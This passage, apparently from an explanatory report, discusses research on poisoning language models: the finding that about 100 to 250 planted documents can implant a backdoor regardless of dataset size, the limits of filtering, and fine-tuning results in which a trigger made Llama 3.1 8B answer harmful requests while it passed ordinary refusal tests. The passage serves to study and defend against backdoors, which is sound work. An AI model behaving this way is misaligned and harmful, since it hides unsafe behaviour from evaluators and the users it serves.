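In every row, planted text makes up about 0.001% of the dataset after filtering. But if the threshold is between 100 and 250 planted documents, as in these experiments, the filter protects only the model trained on the smallest dataset.

A filter that catches 99% of bad text in testing is still worth having. If an attacker planted 250 documents, it would miss only two or three, assuming it catches planted documents at the same rate. That assumption may be wrong if the attacker wrote them to look harmless.

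Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning, where the hidden behavior was answering harmful requests that contained a trigger. For Llama 3.1 8B, increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples hardly changed how many planted examples were needed to produce this behavior. The models still refused harmful requests without the trigger, so an ordinary safety test would have missed the hidden behavior.

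The figure of 250 documents is not a general safety limit, and more complex behaviors may require more. Further training on clean text gradually weakened one of the hidden behaviors. The researchers did not pretrain models larger than 13 billion parameters or test whether behaviors planted in pretraining survive the safety training that normally follows.
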